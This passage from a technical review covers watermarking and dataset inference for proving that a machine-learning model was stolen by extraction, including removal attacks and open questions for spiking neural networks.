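Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show the problem with a tiny network. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if their sum is above 1. As a watermark, it should also answer 1 whenever x₂ is −1, a value that never occurs in normal use. This formula does both, with R(x) = max(0, x) and an answer of 1 if z is positive:

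z = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

For ordinary inputs, z equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the correct rule. If x₂ is −1, z equals x₁, so the answer is 1. An attacker who queried only ordinary inputs obtained this copy:

z = 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1

The copy does the task nearly as well, but if x₂ is −1, z is at most −0.04 and the answer is 0. The watermark has disappeared although the attacker did nothing to remove it.

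Larger networks separate the two tasks in a similar way. Jia and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 32 hidden neurons to give a chosen label to any digit with a white square in the corner. The marked digits activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones.

Poursiami and colleagues' trigger watermark for spiking networks relies on abstract images that an attacker would not send, so an extracted copy would probably lack the watermark. Their boundary watermark might do better, because several extraction attacks deliberately query near class boundaries, where its keys lie.

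### Tying the watermark to the task

Jia and colleagues' remedy, the entangled watermark, makes the network use the same neurons for marked and ordinary inputs. The owner adds a small trigger to images of one class, such as the digit 1, and labels them as another class. The trigger must not make the image look like the new class. For example, a line near the top of a 1 would make it look like a 7, and models that were not copied from the owner's would then also give the owner's label.

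During training, the program alternates ordinary batches with batches that mix marked images and real images of the new class. On the mixed batches it minimises

classification error − κ × (sum of the soft nearest neighbour loss over all layers)

The soft nearest neighbour loss measures how well a layer separates the two groups. For one image, it is the negative logarithm of this fraction:

(sum of e^(−d²/T) over images in the same group) ÷ (sum of e^(−d²/T) over all other images)

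Here d is the distance between two images' activations in that layer, and T sets how much close neighbours count. Suppose T is 1 and a marked image has one marked neighbour at a squared distance of 1 and one real neighbour at 4. The fraction is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If both neighbours are at 1, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. Because the program subtracts this loss, it pulls the two groups together. The owner uses the factor κ to set how much accuracy to risk for a stronger watermark.

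To test the method, Jia and colleagues let an attacker label the target's own training data through queries and train a copy on the answers. The table shows how often the copies gave marked inputs the owner's label, after subtracting the rate for unmarked models:

| Data set | Ordinary trigger watermark | Entangled watermark |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.0% | 58.1% |
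| Fashion-MNIST, deeper network | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Spoken commands | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% |

The average rises from 5.8% to 38.4%, and the owner's model loses an average of 0.81 percentage points of accuracy. Even with the weakest result, an owner could claim ownership of a copy with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries. However, 95% confidence is a low standard for an accusation of theft. Results on CIFAR-10 also varied so much between runs that some copies would carry hardly any watermark.

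### Removing an entangled watermark from the copy

A thief who has trained a surrogate model has its weights and can keep modifying them to try to remove a watermark. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, found that eight existing removal methods could not reliably remove entangled watermarks, because the neurons that carry the watermark also perform the model's normal task. They then designed an attack that can reliably remove these watermarks.

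The attacker needs only a few labelled images, 5% of the data set in the CIFAR-10 tests. The attacker makes large adversarial changes to some of them and gives the altered images random labels, then fine-tunes the copy on both altered and clean images while pushing the output layer away from its original weights. The attacker doesn't need to know the trigger, because a trigger watermark needs a class boundary between an ordinary image and the same image with the trigger, and the random labels disrupt the region where that boundary must lie. The attack reduced the success of every watermark tested by at least 88.79%. For the entangled watermark, it reduced success by 91.25% and the model's accuracy by only 0.54%.

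Xiao and colleagues also propose a replacement, the class-feature watermark. The owner collects varied pictures unrelated to the task and trains the model to treat them all as one class. No marked picture is an altered version of an ordinary one, so the vulnerable boundary does not exist. The training also keeps the marked pictures close together in the network's internal representation, which helps the class survive copying. After both extraction and the removal attack, copies still recognised at least 70.15% of the marked pictures. However, Xiao and colleagues designed the removal attack for older watermarks, and an attack designed for class-feature watermarks might work better.

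Nobody seems to have tried either design on a spiking network. Both would suit an offline device, since the owner builds the watermark in before the sale and needs no record of anyone's queries. The training program would have to measure distances between spiking layers. Membrane potentials are probably better for this than spike counts, which are much coarser. For event data, the trigger could be a small patch of events.

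Random labels from rate encoding should be manageable when the owner checks a copy, because the test relies on the success rate over many queries. If noise lowered that rate from 38% to 30%, and an independently trained model would score 10%, the owner would need roughly twice as many queries. It is less certain that a copy trained on noisy answers would learn the watermark at all.

### Marking the answers instead of the model

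A company that runs its model as a service can put the watermark into its answers. *DAWN* describes a filter that returns wrong answers to a small fraction of queries and records those queries and answers. A surrogate trained on the service's answers memorises the wrong ones too. The owner later sends the recorded queries to a suspected copy and counts how many of the wrong answers it returns.

The filter chooses which queries to mark by computing a 256-bit cryptographic hash of the input and a secret key. If the first half of the hash is below a set limit, the filter returns a wrong answer, using the second half to determine how to shuffle the class scores. A repeated input is therefore always treated the same way, but a client without the key cannot predict how. Because different clients send different inputs, each client's marked answers also identify which account made the copy.

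For a conventional MNIST classifier, 109 marked answers in 25,600 queries (0.43%) are enough to prove ownership. To count as a copy, a suspect model must reproduce more than half of them. Even if the owner checks the suspect against the records of a million clients, the probability of a chance match is below 2⁻⁶⁴. In tests with two extraction attacks on six classifiers, the copies reproduced between 71% and 100% of their marked answers. The wrong labels also lowered the MNIST copy's accuracy, to 79% instead of 95%.

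Attackers have several ways around the filter:

- **Altered inputs.** An attacker can send slightly different versions of an image and discard it if the labels disagree. As a countermeasure, the filter can compute the hash from the model's internal representation of the image, which small changes barely affect. On MNIST, this preserved about 85% of the marked images when the changes were small. The extraction experiments left this step out, so they do not show how well the complete system works.
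- **Discarding answers.** An attacker who throws away 60% of the answers at random should reproduce only about 40% of the marks, which fails the rule, but needs two and a half times as many queries. The owner could respond with a looser rule. An unrelated model would match 33 of 109 marks only about four times in a billion, which is convincing if the owner suspects one particular client.
- **Retraining.** Fine-tuning the copy, or extracting a second copy from it, can remove the marks without hurting accuracy if the attacker has plenty of natural images.
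- **Many accounts.** The marked fraction must grow with the number of accounts that share the work. For 35 accounts, a classifier with 256 classes would still give under 1% wrong answers, but the MNIST classifier would need about 15%. Anthropic's accusation involved about 24,000 accounts.

Xiao and colleagues did not include DAWN in their 2025 tests. DAWN's marked images have no trigger, so the results do not show whether the new removal attack would work on it.

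### Why wrong answers suit spiking models badly

DAWN relies on a repeated query returning the same answer, but a rate-encoded network may return a different one. The consequences below are inferences, since no published test covers them.

The internal representation would change with every new set of random spikes, so the filter might mark an image in one query and not in the next. The owner could avoid this by using direct encoding or by computing the hash from the image itself, though hashing the image would give weaker protection against altered inputs.

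The model's accidental errors would also hide DAWN's deliberate ones. At the output consistency Moshruba and Parsa measured on CIFAR-10, about 19,000 of 100,000 answers to real images would differ from the model's usual label, and DAWN would add 109 marked answers. An attacker has good reason to train the copy to ignore isolated odd labels, which would also weaken the watermark. Something similar happened in one of DAWN's tests on a small conventional CIFAR-10 model, where dropout, a common way to discourage memorising, left the copy with 75% accuracy but only 35% of the marks.

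An offline device could hold the key and mark answers by itself, but the owner would not know which inputs the buyer had sent. The device could log the marked inputs, since 109 digits take up only about 0.1 MB, but the log would stay in the buyer's hands. The deliberately wrong answers could also be dangerous. At the MNIST rate, a sensor that classifies its input ten times a second would give one every 23 seconds on average. DAWN is therefore practical only for a spiking model that runs on the owner's server.

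### Looking for traces of the training data

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) tests for copying without adding anything to the model or its answers. The test works because training tends to push a model's class boundaries away from its training examples. If a suspected copy's boundaries are also unusually far from the owner's private examples, the copy probably learned from those examples, directly or through the owner's model.

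A simple linear classifier shows where the effect comes from. Training adds each example, including its random noise, to the weights. When the owner later tests the same example, its noise matches the copy in the weights, which raises the score for the correct class. New examples don't get this increase. The increase is too small to identify a single training example reliably, but averaging over many examples can reveal it.

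With label-only access to a suspected copy, the owner measures distances by a "blind walk":

1. Take a private example and add random noise in steps, always in the same direction, until the label changes.
2. Record how far the walk went, and repeat with other directions to get 30 distances.
3. Do the same for public examples that the owner's model never saw in training.
4. Feed the distances to a small network, trained beforehand on the owner's model, that scores how much each example looks like private training data.
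5. Use a statistical test to compare the average scores of the two groups.

The result is a p-value, the probability that an innocent model would produce so large a difference. With ten private examples, Maini and colleagues obtained these values:

| Suspected model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's model itself | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Surrogate trained on labels | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
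| Surrogate trained on probabilities | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Independent model | 0.675 | 1 |

The evidence is weakest for copies made through queries. On CIFAR-100, ten examples are not enough to support an accusation of such copying, but Maini and colleagues report that fewer than 50 are enough in most cases. Testing 100 examples takes up to 30,000 queries, which a suspicious competitor might notice.

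The p-values are also less trustworthy than they look. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that the test can give a confident false positive for an independent model trained on different data of the same kind. They analysed a version of the linear classifier with ten noise features, few enough for it to be accurate. By their formula, an owner with 50,000 training examples who reveals ten of them would falsely accuse an independent model 49% of the time. Revealing 10,000 would reduce this only to 31%. They also found false positives in experiments with realistic networks.

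Thieves can also escape the test through adversarial training, which moves the boundaries away from all examples, private or not, and so hides the difference the test relies on. Szyller and colleagues used it to evade detection even for a model trained directly on the stolen data, though its accuracy fell by about 6 to 13 percentage points.

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) aims to remove the method's need for comparison models and for data known to be outside the training set. It cites 2025 work on estimating how much of a data set a model used and on replacing missing comparison data with synthetic data.

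### Dataset inference on a spiking network

Dataset inference needs no change to the model and no query log, so an owner could use it on a copy of a device already on sale. But it depends on traces of the training data, and the membership inference studies suggest that spiking networks retain fewer of them. If the scores of training examples and other examples follow bell curves of equal width, the gap Moshruba and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 implies that an owner would need about 16 times as many private examples for a spiking network as for a conventional one to get equally strong evidence. The smaller gap Guan and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 with four time steps implies only about 1.5 times as many. Both figures are for the original models, and a surrogate probably carries weaker traces. Nobody seems to have run dataset inference on a spiking network.

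Random labels also affect the blind walk. If a rate-encoded copy returns an unusual label in 4% of queries, a third of all ten-step walks will end too early by chance. Taking the majority of five answers at every step would largely prevent this, but would increase the number of queries from 30,000 to 150,000. If the thief trained a conventional surrogate, as Moshruba and Parsa's attacker does, the copy's labels are repeatable and the problem affects only the measurements on the owner's model. With event data, each step of the walk would add or delete events.

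The training data must also be private. Anyone can download DVS128 Gesture, so traces of it in a competitor's model don't prove that the model was copied. Private recordings from epilepsy patients would be much better evidence, but the owner would have to send some of them to the competitor's service to run the test, and the patients may not have consented to that. A court-appointed expert with a copy of the competitor's model could run the test without sending the competitor the recordings.
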